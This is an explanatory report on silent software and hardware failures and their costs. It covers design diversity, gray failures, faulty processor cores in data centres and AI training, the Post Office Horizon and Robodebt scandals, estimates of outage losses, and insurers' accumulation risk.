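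The experiment's figures support a fairly favourable view of voting among different programs. On average, a single program failed on 702 tests in a million. Calculations from the table above show that two programs chosen at random would both have failed on about 13, and at least two of three would have failed on about 37. Voting among three programs would therefore have made failure about 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, failure would have been more than 600 times rarer, but a 19-fold reduction is still much better than using three copies of the same program, which would have brought no improvement.

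These averages somewhat overstate the value of diversity. One very poor program caused about half of all the failures, and much of the benefit of voting was protection against choosing that program. More testing might have exposed it for less money than writing two more programs.

Teams can also deliberately try to make their programs fail differently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, showed that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely. Suppose that half of the programs written by one method fail on a certain 1% of inputs, and half of those written by another method fail on a different 1%. A program from the first group and one from the second would then never fail on the same input. Two methods with such different weaknesses are hard to find, especially when both start from the same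 specification, because an error in the specification may end up in every team's program.

It is also very hard to prove that two programs are different enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at extremely low failure rates. If a pair fails together only once in a billion hours on average, someone testing 1,000 pairs day and night would wait an average of more than a century to see the first joint failure.

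### What a different backup costs

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. This long confined the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with the method again, although different AI models can also make the same mistakes. But writing the programs is only part of the cost. NATS told the CAA panel that the main obstacle was the cost of developing different programs, fitting them into the rest of the system, and showing that they were safe. NATS does pay for different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic control company that did so for flight plans.

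Running two different programs is most useful when the system can do something safe if they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed too much, because the crew could land without it. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system needed to determine which program was right. Ariane 5 had no similar safe option, because a rocket cannot stop in flight.

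People are a very different kind of backup from a computer, and they were the only one NATS had left on 28 August 2023. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to do 80% of the computer's work by hand through the seven busiest months. With one such failure every seven to nine years, those staff would have paid for themselves if they had prevented the whole loss, which assumes that they would have kept nearly all flights moving. NATS expected so much typing to introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk, and the panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the expansion.

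## Wrong results that raise no alarm

The NATS program stopped because it had calculated that an aircraft left British airspace before entering it, which is impossible. Most wrong results are at least possible, so the program keeps running, and people and other programs go on using the results. For example, if a computer records one cash delivery four times, the record looks like four deliveries, and a file whose size is wrongly calculated as zero looks like an empty file.

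### What monitoring can detect

Most monitoring tests whether a system responds. A common method is the heartbeat, a short message that a program sends every few seconds to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, other software restarts the program or gives its work to another machine. Heartbeats need few resources and suit almost any program, but they don't detect wrong answers. An AI service whose answers have become worse, for example, still sends its heartbeats on time. Testing whether answers are right is much harder because the monitor needs a second way to find the right answer.

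Heartbeats can even miss failures that are obvious to users. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user of a system observes a fault and the system's own monitor does not. In some Azure incidents, customers' virtual machines (computers simulated in software) lost their network connections. The monitor still received their heartbeats by an internal route, so no repair began until a customer reported the problem.

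| | Users notice nothing | Users notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects nothing | A healthy system, or an error that nobody has seen | Gray failure |
| Monitor detects a problem | Early warning | Ordinary failure, so repair begins |

Spare equipment can make gray failures worse. Suppose a request needs answers from m servers, and each answer travels through one of n network switches, chosen at random. The chance that the request depends on one particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 4 switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7%. The network sends traffic around a switch that stops completely, but it keeps using one that only loses an occasional message, so almost every request is at risk of delay. Each added switch is another that could fail this way.

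Huang and colleagues believed that gray failure was behind most cloud incidents, although they gave no count. People complain about slow or broken service, but a wrong number may draw no complaints for years. Until it does, the system that produced it belongs in the same box of the table as a healthy one.

### Processors that miscalculate

Facebook, now Meta, stores many files compressed. When someone asks for a file, a program calculates its uncompressed size and skips the file if the size is zero. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how some non-empty files went missing at this step. Engineers recorded every step on every machine involved and traced the losses to one computer, whose logs showed no errors.

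The fault was in core 59, one of the calculating units on the computer's processor chip. It always computed 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156. Yet it correctly computed 1.1 to the power of 52 as 142. Some of its other mistakes were harder to spot, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854. A file disappeared when its size was computed as zero, which someone might notice, but a wrong size above zero could leave the file only cut short.

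The company then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, or roughly one machine in a thousand. Earlier studies, which introduced errors to imitate the effects of radiation, had put the rate of such faults at about one in a million. Dixit and colleagues found that the faults in their machines were mostly repeatable and pointed to causes such as manufacturing flaws and wear.

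*Cores that don't count*, by Govindaraju (2021) and other Google engineers, reports the same problem. According to the extracts in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), the engineers discovered it after a correct and apparently harmless change to a shared piece of software made servers use some rare instructions more often. The change exposed a hidden defect in the chips of a few machines, which began to corrupt data. Google kept its exact figures secret but put the rate at "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", which is close to Facebook's.

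One of Google's faulty cores encrypted data incorrectly and made the matching mistake when it decrypted them. A test on that core therefore returned the original data, but decrypting the same data on any other core produced gibberish. A system that checks its own work can repeat its own mistake, so a useful check has to be done by a different system.

### One wrong number in a training run

A faulty core in an ordinary data centre damages only the work that passes through it, but when a large AI model is being trained, the damage spreads much further. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, each work out small adjustments to the model, called gradients, from their own share of the data. The system combines the gradients and applies the result to every copy of the model, so one wrong gradient can affect all the copies in a single step. *Exploring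 Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) credits this point to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips, and that Google encountered it every week or two while training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) also gives an expected interval of one to two weeks for large training runs, and repeats the figure that one in a thousand of Meta's machines is affected. The training figures count only corruption that somebody eventually noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

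How much harm this does is less clear. If a wrong value turns into "not a number", a marker for an undefined result, it can spread through the calculation and halt the run, which wastes time but is easy to notice. A small error in one step may disappear as later steps adjust the model again. But a chip with a permanent fault can add small errors at many steps. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that these could build up over billions of updates and leave a slightly worse model, though it calls the cumulative effect largely unexplored. Such damage would be hard to detect because nobody has an error-free copy of the model for comparison.

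### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, recorded their sales and cash deliveries on it. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted the cash actually there. The Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay any shortfall.

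In December 2019, the High Court found, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, that defects in Horizon had created false shortfalls. One defect affected the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. Someone there confirmed the arrival of £8,000 in cash, the screen froze, and each further press of the same key recorded the delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries instead of one, so its records showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. The four entries added up correctly, so checking Horizon's arithmetic could not reveal the mistake, but a receipt for the cash could have.

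English courts nevertheless presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until Parliament changed the law in 1999, prosecutors had to show that it was. Afterwards, an accused sub-postmaster had to find some sign of a fault in a system whose technical records the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, spoke of "misplaced reliance" on Horizon in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. He was satisfied that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

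Even if the system had been very reliable, a shortfall it reported would have been poor proof of theft. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and that the software creates a false shortfall only once in 10,000 accounts. That is one false shortfall a week, or 832 over 16 years. Prosecutors look only at the accounts that show a shortfall, and the share of those that are false is far higher than one in 10,000.

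Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters because of Horizon between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, a report on the first volume of the inquiry's findings. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen says "over 700" in *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*, which probably leaves out cases that other authorities prosecuted. Williams, the inquiry's chair, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

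Far more people lost money than went to court. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* says that 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion in compensation, an average of about £132,000 each. That statement came out before the main compensation scheme was due to close to new applicants on 31 January 2026, so the total has probably risen. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) shows that the rest of his inquiry report was still unfinished in July 2026. Police are waiting for it before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

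### Robodebt

Horizon's false shortfalls came from software defects, but Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, produced false debts even though its software worked as designed.

How much benefit a person could receive in a fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight, which they reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took the person's yearly income from tax office data, divided it equally among the year's fortnights, and compared this average with the reported figure. If the average was higher, the program inferred that the person had under-reported. Unless the person sent evidence that disproved this, the agency demanded the money back.

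Consider a cook who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were different.)

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
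|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The tax office's total, the cook's reports and the program's division are all correct. The only error is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. The method would have worked for someone with a steady wage, but people mostly claim benefits in weeks when they earn little, so averaging over the whole year tends to overstate their income in those weeks. The errors therefore went mainly against the recipients.

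The scheme also treated a failure to respond as agreement. It covered tax years back to 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips from several years earlier. Others could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The government claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report that called for a royal commission. *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, a later article in The Independent, gives slightly higher figures of more than 440,000 people and A$1.76 billion in debts "cancelled and refunded". Much of that sum was debt that people had never paid, so the government returned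 less cash than the figure suggests.

The government distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. A court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Under the division described in the Federal Court of Australia's (2025) notice to claimants, A$403.55 million of this was for claims and nearly all the rest was for the company that had funded the lawsuit. If 440,000 people shared the claims money equally, each would get a little over A$900. The Independent put the total for cancelled debts, refunds and compensation at about A$2.4 billion, whereas the scheme's backers had expected it to recover A$1.7 billion.

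As early as 2014, the department responsible for welfare policy had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases. The agency running the scheme paused it after heavy public criticism at the end of 2016. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, decided that the scheme complied with the law, and the agency resumed it. The agency did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful.

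### How far the software was to blame

These two scandals may seem out of place among software failures because people's decisions contributed to both. The Robodebt program did what its designers had asked, and a clerk could have calculated the same false debts by hand. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the four other people it investigated. In the Post Office scandal, people decided to prosecute. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said in its statement on the inquiry's first volume that "lots of people made choices over two decades" (Post Office, 2025).

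This objection is largely right about Robodebt. The main causes were an unlawful method and officials who persisted with it, and better programming would have produced the same wrong debts. Automation contributed mostly by applying one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. The case for calling Horizon a software failure is stronger because its defects created the shortfalls, although people chose to turn them into criminal cases.

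Institutions also affect how long an error lasts. A wrong debt or a false shortfall looks like a correct one, so officials can deny the error for years, which they could not have done with Microsoft's email outage.

### Error rate and delay

The loss rule for Knight Capital can include errors that affect only some of a system's decisions:

harm ≈ decisions per day × share that are wrong × harm per wrong decision × days until someone corrects it

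Robodebt's losses built up much more slowly than those from Knight's runaway orders. People repaid almost A$752 million over roughly four years, or about A$500,000 a day, which Knight lost in a few seconds. Robodebt's total was still larger because nobody stopped it for so long.

The same is true of ordinary payroll mistakes. National Australia Bank underpaid 65,999 current and former employees between 2012 and 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka 66 bin çalışanına*. The causes included outdated payroll technology and poor record-keeping. The bank owed A$127 million in missing pay, or about A$1,900 a person, plus A$34 million in interest because it had taken so long to pay. In AI training, delay may matter even more than the rule suggests, because each step builds on the last.

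### Checks that find silent errors

Accountants have long used reconciliation, which compares one record with another that someone else made for a different purpose. A daily comparison of Horizon's cash deliveries with the receipts would have caught the extra £24,000. For Robodebt, the agency would have needed employers' fortnightly payslips, because the yearly tax total matched everything the cook had reported. Reconciliation takes staff time, and differences often have innocent causes, such as a payment that one side recorded a day late.

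Recomputing a random sample of results takes less work. If a share p of all results is wrong, a sample of k has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of including at least one wrong result. When 1% are wrong, 300 cases give a 95% chance of finding one. If 30% of Robodebt's demands had been wrong, ten cases would have given a 97% chance. Whoever checks the sample has to use a different method from the original, because repeating Robodebt's averaging would have confirmed every false debt.

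Processors are easier to test because engineers can give them calculations with known answers. Dixit and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Engineers can test machines that are already out of service for maintenance, which takes little extra work but reaches few machines. They can also take every machine out of service on a schedule, such as every 15 days, or run very small tests alongside normal work without slowing it down. With a 15-day schedule, a core that goes bad at a random moment stays in use for about a week on average, even if the test always catches it.

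Some calculations can be checked without repeating them. One is multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes up much of an AI model's computing time. A program can add up each column of the first table and multiply that row of totals by the second table. The result should match the column totals of the answer. For two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications and the check only about a million. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes checksums of this kind as an efficient way to detect and correct errors. Because computers round most numbers, the program has to accept small differences, so it can miss small errors.

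*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a related approach in AI training. Its system recomputes one part of each training step, checks another part for suspicious changes, and repeats the step if something seems wrong. In an experiment that deliberately corrupted the training of two small language models, the system caught 71% of the errors in one and 63% in the other. It caught about 86% and 78% of the errors that changed 100,000 numbers at once, but only 43% and 41% of those that changed ten. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps, so unnecessary repeats would add little computation. Missed errors are the bigger problem, because more than half of the smallest ones got through, and they may add up if a permanently faulty chip keeps making them.

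Complaints can reveal errors that no technical check covers, if someone counts them. One sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall might be a thief, but if hundreds who have never met report shortfalls after getting the same system, a common cause is much more likely. Staff who treat each complaint as a separate dispute will miss that pattern. Railton admitted that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

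The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several ways to expose such patterns. They include better channels for front-line staff to report problems, a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and the publication of automated decision rules so that outside experts can examine them. These would have helped with Robodebt, where there were many warning signs. Complaints are less useful when each person loses little. At National Australia Bank, individual repayments started at A$5, and few people would check 14 years of payslips for that.

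## What these failures cost, compared with attacks

National Australia Bank could calculate the cost of its payroll errors because it had pay records for everyone they affected. Nobody has such records for an outage that reaches millions of people at thousands of companies, so analysts have to estimate the cost from partial information. Two serious estimates of the same outage can differ by a factor of ten or more.

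### Economic and insured losses

An economic loss is the total cost of an event to the people and businesses it affects, including lost sales, idle staff, repairs and hotel rooms for stranded passengers. An insured loss is the part that insurers pay. News reports often quote one without saying which, although the economic loss from an outage can be ten or even seventy times the insured loss.

Most of the firms that make these estimates work in or for the insurance industry. CyberCube, Moody's and Kovrr sell models of cyber risk, Parametrix insures companies against cloud outages, and Morningstar DBRS rates insurers' credit. Guy Carpenter, which published *A Closer Look* (2024), is a broker that arranges reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Anderson Economic Group is a Michigan research firm that also estimates the cost of strikes.

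Four attacks are useful for comparison. In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread a destructive program called NotPetya through a genuine update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it disabled companies around the world. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes American medical bills, with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Hackers also disrupted CDK Global, which supplies software to American car dealers, for about three weeks that year. An attack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks.

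| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | | |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $15 billion (Parametrix); $1 billion (Anderson) | $1.5–3 billion (Parametrix); $400 million–1.5 billion (CyberCube); $300 million–1 billion (Guy Carpenter) |
| AWS, October 2025 | – | $22 million on average, US policies only (Moody's); up to $581 million (CyberCube) |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | $7 billion (Anderson) | Under $100 million, at most $350 million (CyberCube); $300–500 million (Morningstar DBRS); up to $700 million (Kovrr) |
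| FAA ground stop, November 2026 | $1.9 billion (Anderson) | – |
| **Attacks** | | |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion (White House) | About $3 billion (Property Claim Services) |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion (UnitedHealth) | – |
| CDK Global, 2024 | $1 billion (Anderson) | – |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | – |

(A dash means that the estimators named in that row gave no figure.)

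The economic figures do not all cover the same things. UnitedHealth counted its own costs but not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that could not collect payment. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, included losses at the carmaker's suppliers and dealers.

### Why estimates of one outage differ

Moody's and CyberCube's loss estimates for the AWS outage measure different things. Ali's *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* gives $22 million as the average result of Moody's model for US cyber policies, with a 95% chance that the loss would not exceed $76 million. CyberCube's $581 million is the top of its range. That is 26 times Moody's average, but about eight times Moody's upper figure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *After AWS, Microsoft Faces Wide Azure Outage Before Earnings* quoted only CyberCube's top figure, and CRN's *Microsoft’s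 Eight-Hour Azure Outage* referred to "potentially hundreds of millions of dollars", so the highest estimate was the one many readers saw.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a loss. Suppose an online shop sells $100,000 of goods a day and an outage closes it for a day. If 80% of the customers come back the next day, the shop has lost $20,000 in sales. If the goods would have cost it 70 cents per dollar of sales, it has lost $6,000 in profit. An analyst could defend reporting $100,000 in disrupted sales, $20,000 in lost sales or $6,000 in lost profit, and the largest figure is nearly 17 times the smallest.

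Losses also depend on which businesses an outage hits. In Moody's analysis of the AWS outage, real estate and construction had the second-largest share of the disruption but were not among the five sectors with the largest insured losses, a list led by retail. A shop that cannot take orders loses sales immediately, while an estate agent can usually call a client back later.

The two economic estimates for CrowdStrike are even harder to reconcile. TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* says Parametrix's chief executive told Reuters that the worldwide loss was about $15 billion. Tech Economy reported an estimate of $1 billion from Patrick Anderson, who runs Anderson Economic Group. Divided among the 8.5 million crashed devices, the estimates are about $1,760 and $120 per device. The higher figure would be far too high for a typical office laptop but not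 for an airport check-in computer or a hospital server, and some businesses lost money even though none of their computers crashed. Anderson's estimate is probably too low because he gave it while the outage was still going on, but that doesn't confirm the $15 billion figure.

Anderson's estimate for Microsoft is much higher. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reported his firm's figure of roughly $7 billion for employers and users, with about 420 million people affected. That is about $17 a person, or perhaps half an hour of an office worker's time in a rich country. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours, but many of those people slept through part of it or hardly needed email that day, and others answered their messages the next morning. If people made up half of the lost time later, an estimate that ignored this would be twice the actual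 cost.

Standard hourly costs are not a reliable way to estimate these losses. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites the software company Splunk's figure of about $900,000 for each hour of downtime. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies, described in Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026). If 2,000 such companies had each lost $900,000 an hour for 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, they would have lost about $43 billion, six times Anderson's total for everyone. The hourly figure is probably too high here because losing email costs a company much less than losing its shop or factory.

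The estimates of Microsoft's insured losses differ partly because analysts made them at different times. Morningstar DBRS warned that its estimate of $300–500 million could change with the length of the outage, which suggests the outage was not yet over. The $700 million estimate was also preliminary, and reports disagree about its origin. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) attributes it to the insurance broker Acrisure, while CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026) attributes it to Shalom Bublil, a co-founder of Kovrr. Kovrr seems the more likely source because CafeF names a specific person.

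CyberCube's lower estimate rests on its judgement, reported in Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*, that email is "not in the critical transaction path of most businesses" and that workers easily switched to other ways of communicating. The company also noted that no data corruption had been reported. These are good reasons to expect the insured loss to be small compared with the number of people affected, though they apply less well to a business that takes its orders by email.

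### Why insurers pay so little

Older and narrower cyber policies pay only after a security failure, such as a break-in or a malicious program. Under such a policy, an insurer could probably reject a claim based on Microsoft's statement alone that nobody had attacked it. The customer needs system-failure cover, which pays for losses when technology fails without an attack. Bracewell's *You Haven’t Got Mail* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies considering a claim, says many policies added this cover after the CrowdStrike outage, sometimes with a lower limit. Tom Dryden of the insurance broker McGill and Partners said that competition among insurers had made such cover common for failures at large technology suppliers, Infobae reported.

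Even with this cover, a policy may apply only to the customer's own computers, and the servers that failed in November belonged to Microsoft. The customer then needs an extension, known as dependent or contingent business interruption cover, for losses caused by a supplier. Some policies include any cloud provider with a written contract, while others require the customer to list each supplier. Many of these policies exclude infrastructure such as electricity and telephone networks. Bracewell expects some insurers to argue that a service as widely used as Microsoft 365 is infrastructure too.

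Policies also have a waiting period, the time an interruption must last before the insurer pays, which is often eight to 12 hours. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re put it at four hours for small firms and 12 or more for large ones, according to Infobae. Suppose a firm loses $10,000 an hour for 24 hours, and its policy has a 12-hour waiting period. Some policies would cover the full $240,000, while others would cover only the last 12 hours, or $120,000.

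Waiting periods explain much of Moody's low estimate for AWS. Moody's assumed a ten-hour waiting period and deducted it from each claim, so a customer that was down for the entire 14½ hours would have collected for about 4½, and one that recovered as soon as the database did would have collected nothing. Ali adds that some firms would not bother to file small claims.

The length of Microsoft's outage depends on what one measures. One timeline gives 23 hours and 50 minutes, ten minutes short of the 24-hour waiting period that some insurers use for failures at suppliers, so a claim under such a policy could fail. But Microsoft did not declare the service fully restored until early on 14 November, roughly 36 hours after the first reports, and CyberCube counted 38 hours, 18 of them severe. Bracewell advises customers to count until their own operations were back to normal, so a firm with a day's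 backlog of email may have a better claim than it would under the timeline.

The customer must also prove that it lost money. Andrea DeField, a lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, pointed out in the Infobae report that some businesses' revenue may have been delayed rather than lost. A shop that sells through promotional emails might be able to show that it lost sales for good, but an accountant who sent a bill on Monday instead of Friday could not. The accountant might still face a claim from a client whose deadline she missed.

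Ordinary property insurance is unlikely to fill the gap because it generally requires physical damage. Most broad property policies also exclude latent defects, and Microsoft used that term for the fault in its gateway. Bracewell expects insurers to cite the term when Microsoft's customers make claims. Microsoft's published account is valuable to engineers, but it may weaken some customers' property claims while helping their system-failure claims.

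### What the supplier pays

Customers bear most of the uninsured loss. Microsoft owes them credits for missing the service level it promised, but it has not disclosed the total. Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, said the outage would reduce annual revenue growth in Microsoft 365's commercial cloud service by one to two percentage points. One point is worth more than $200 million. *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that CNBC estimated the lost revenue at nearly $500 million, which is close to the value of two points.

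Even $500 million is only about 7% of the $7 billion that Anderson's firm estimated for employers and users, and about 0.5% of Microsoft's expected revenue for the quarter. A supplier that pays such a small share of the damage has less reason to prevent an outage than its customers would like. The outage may cost it more later. Ehsan expects large customers to cite the outage to seek lower prices when they renew their contracts, though he does not expect many to leave.

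### Ten thousand firms and one supplier

Insurers limit their cover for supplier failures partly because of accumulation risk, the risk that one failure can produce thousands of claims on the same day. In Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims*, the consultancy Deloitte India warns that a ransomware campaign or a cloud outage could affect many policyholders at once. The article found no evidence that the Microsoft outage had produced thousands of claims.

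Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any year. It will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms will claim in a typical year, and the standard deviation of total claims, a measure of how far they usually stray from the average, is about $10 million. If the insurer collects $150 million a year in premiums, claims will almost never exceed that amount.

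Now suppose that all 10,000 firms depend on one supplier and suffer their losses only when it fails, which also has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The average annual payout is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing unless the supplier fails, and then it pays $10 billion. The standard deviation is about $1 billion. Over several centuries, the same premiums of $150 million a year would probably be enough. But if the supplier fails in the tenth year, the insurer will have collected only $1.5 billion and will go bankrupt unless it has other money.

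Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. For n firms that each have a probability p of losing an amount A, the standard deviation is:

A × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here r is the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $10 million to about $100 million. An insurer comparing two customers' records would hardly notice a correlation that small, but its effect adds up across nearly 50 million pairs of customers.

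Selling more policies makes an insurer's total losses more predictable when the losses are independent. With 40,000 firms instead of 10,000, the standard deviation falls from about 10% of the expected loss to 5%. If all the firms depend on the same supplier, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the expected loss however many policies the insurer sells. The insurer can look for customers who use different suppliers, buy reinsurance or limit what it pays for one event. After the CrowdStrike outage, some insurers added lower limits or exclusions for a single failure that affects many customers. No court has yet tested these clauses, according to Bracewell.

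Actual failures have so far cost far less than the extreme case. Guy Carpenter estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of the companies that have cyber insurance. The update's insured loss of $300 million to $1 billion would be about 2% to 6% of the $15.8 billion insurers collected in cyber premiums. CyberCube expected Microsoft's outage to cost at most 2% of premiums. Guy Carpenter was more concerned that several mid-sized events could happen in the same year. It listed five since May 2023 and thought together they could cost insurers more than 10% of a year's premiums.

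### How often failures and attacks cause outages

The best official counts come from industries that must report serious incidents. European telecom companies report theirs to national regulators, which pass the reports to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 of these incidents and measures harm in user hours, so 1,000 people without service for two hours count as 2,000.

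| Cause | Incidents | User hours lost | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 (60%) | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural events | 25 (13%) | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 (8%) | 184 million | 12.3 million |

An average malicious incident led to two and a half times as many lost user hours as an average system failure, but there were so few malicious incidents that they caused only about 11% of the total, or 184 million user hours. Hacking probably accounts for very little of that, because the hours lost to the main malicious causes, which were arson, cable cuts and cable theft, add up to the full 184 million. Hacking may still have played some part, since an incident can have more than one cause. Faulty software changes and updates alone accounted for 515 million lost user hours.

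The shares vary a lot from year to year. In 2023, system failures caused the loss of 3,439 million user hours, more than six times as many as in 2024, while malicious actions caused the loss of 214 million. A few very large outages can therefore change the ranking, and 2024 had bad floods and storms. Malicious actions still caused a small share of the lost hours in both years.

System failures also outnumber cybersecurity incidents at banks and other financial firms in the EU. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents. System failures accounted for 51% of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and only 10% were related to cybersecurity, according to Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA*. Almost a third began with a failure at an outside organization, such as a technology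 supplier.

These figures probably overstate the number of separate failures, because every affected bank must report the same event. If an outage at a shared supplier affects 50 banks, it is counted 50 times. In February 2025, for example, an outage of TARGET2, a system that banks use to pay each other, produced a visible peak in the reports. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The authorities also left out about 15% of the incidents because no final report had arrived by their deadline. If firms take longer to investigate attacks, the 10% figure for attacks may be somewhat too low.

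Splunk's survey gives a much higher share for attacks. CRN reported that cybersecurity problems caused about 30% of downtime events in the survey, compared with 43% for network and IT problems and 24% for application or infrastructure failures. Splunk sells monitoring and security software, and the survey relies on what executives remember and choose to report. Its respondents also work for the world's largest companies, which may attract more attackers. But in the survey, as in the official counts, most downtime has other causes.

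### Do failures rival attacks?

The largest failures seem comparable with the largest attacks in economic cost. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost $15 billion, and the White House estimated that NotPetya cost $10 billion. The comparison is weak, however, because the two estimates used different methods, and Anderson's estimate for CrowdStrike is a tenth of the NotPetya figure.

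Estimates by the same person are easier to compare. Anderson estimated that the CrowdStrike failure and the attack on CDK Global each cost about $1 billion. The CrowdStrike update disrupted many industries, most of them for days, while the CDK attack disrupted one industry for about three weeks. The $2.5 billion loss from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was even more concentrated, centring on a single manufacturer. A failure that briefly affects many organisations can do as much harm as an attack that stops a few for weeks.

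The losses in November 2026 are another reason to take failures seriously. Anderson's firm estimated that the Microsoft outage and the ground stop caused $6.1 billion in losses in the United States, more than half of its estimate for the Northeast blackout of 2003, which is $10.7 billion in today's money. He told CBS News that businesses "need to spend more time and money" on preventing botched software upgrades. His firm also claims that technology disruptions now cost more than strikes and even major natural disasters, but that comparison is less useful here because it counts failures and attacks together.

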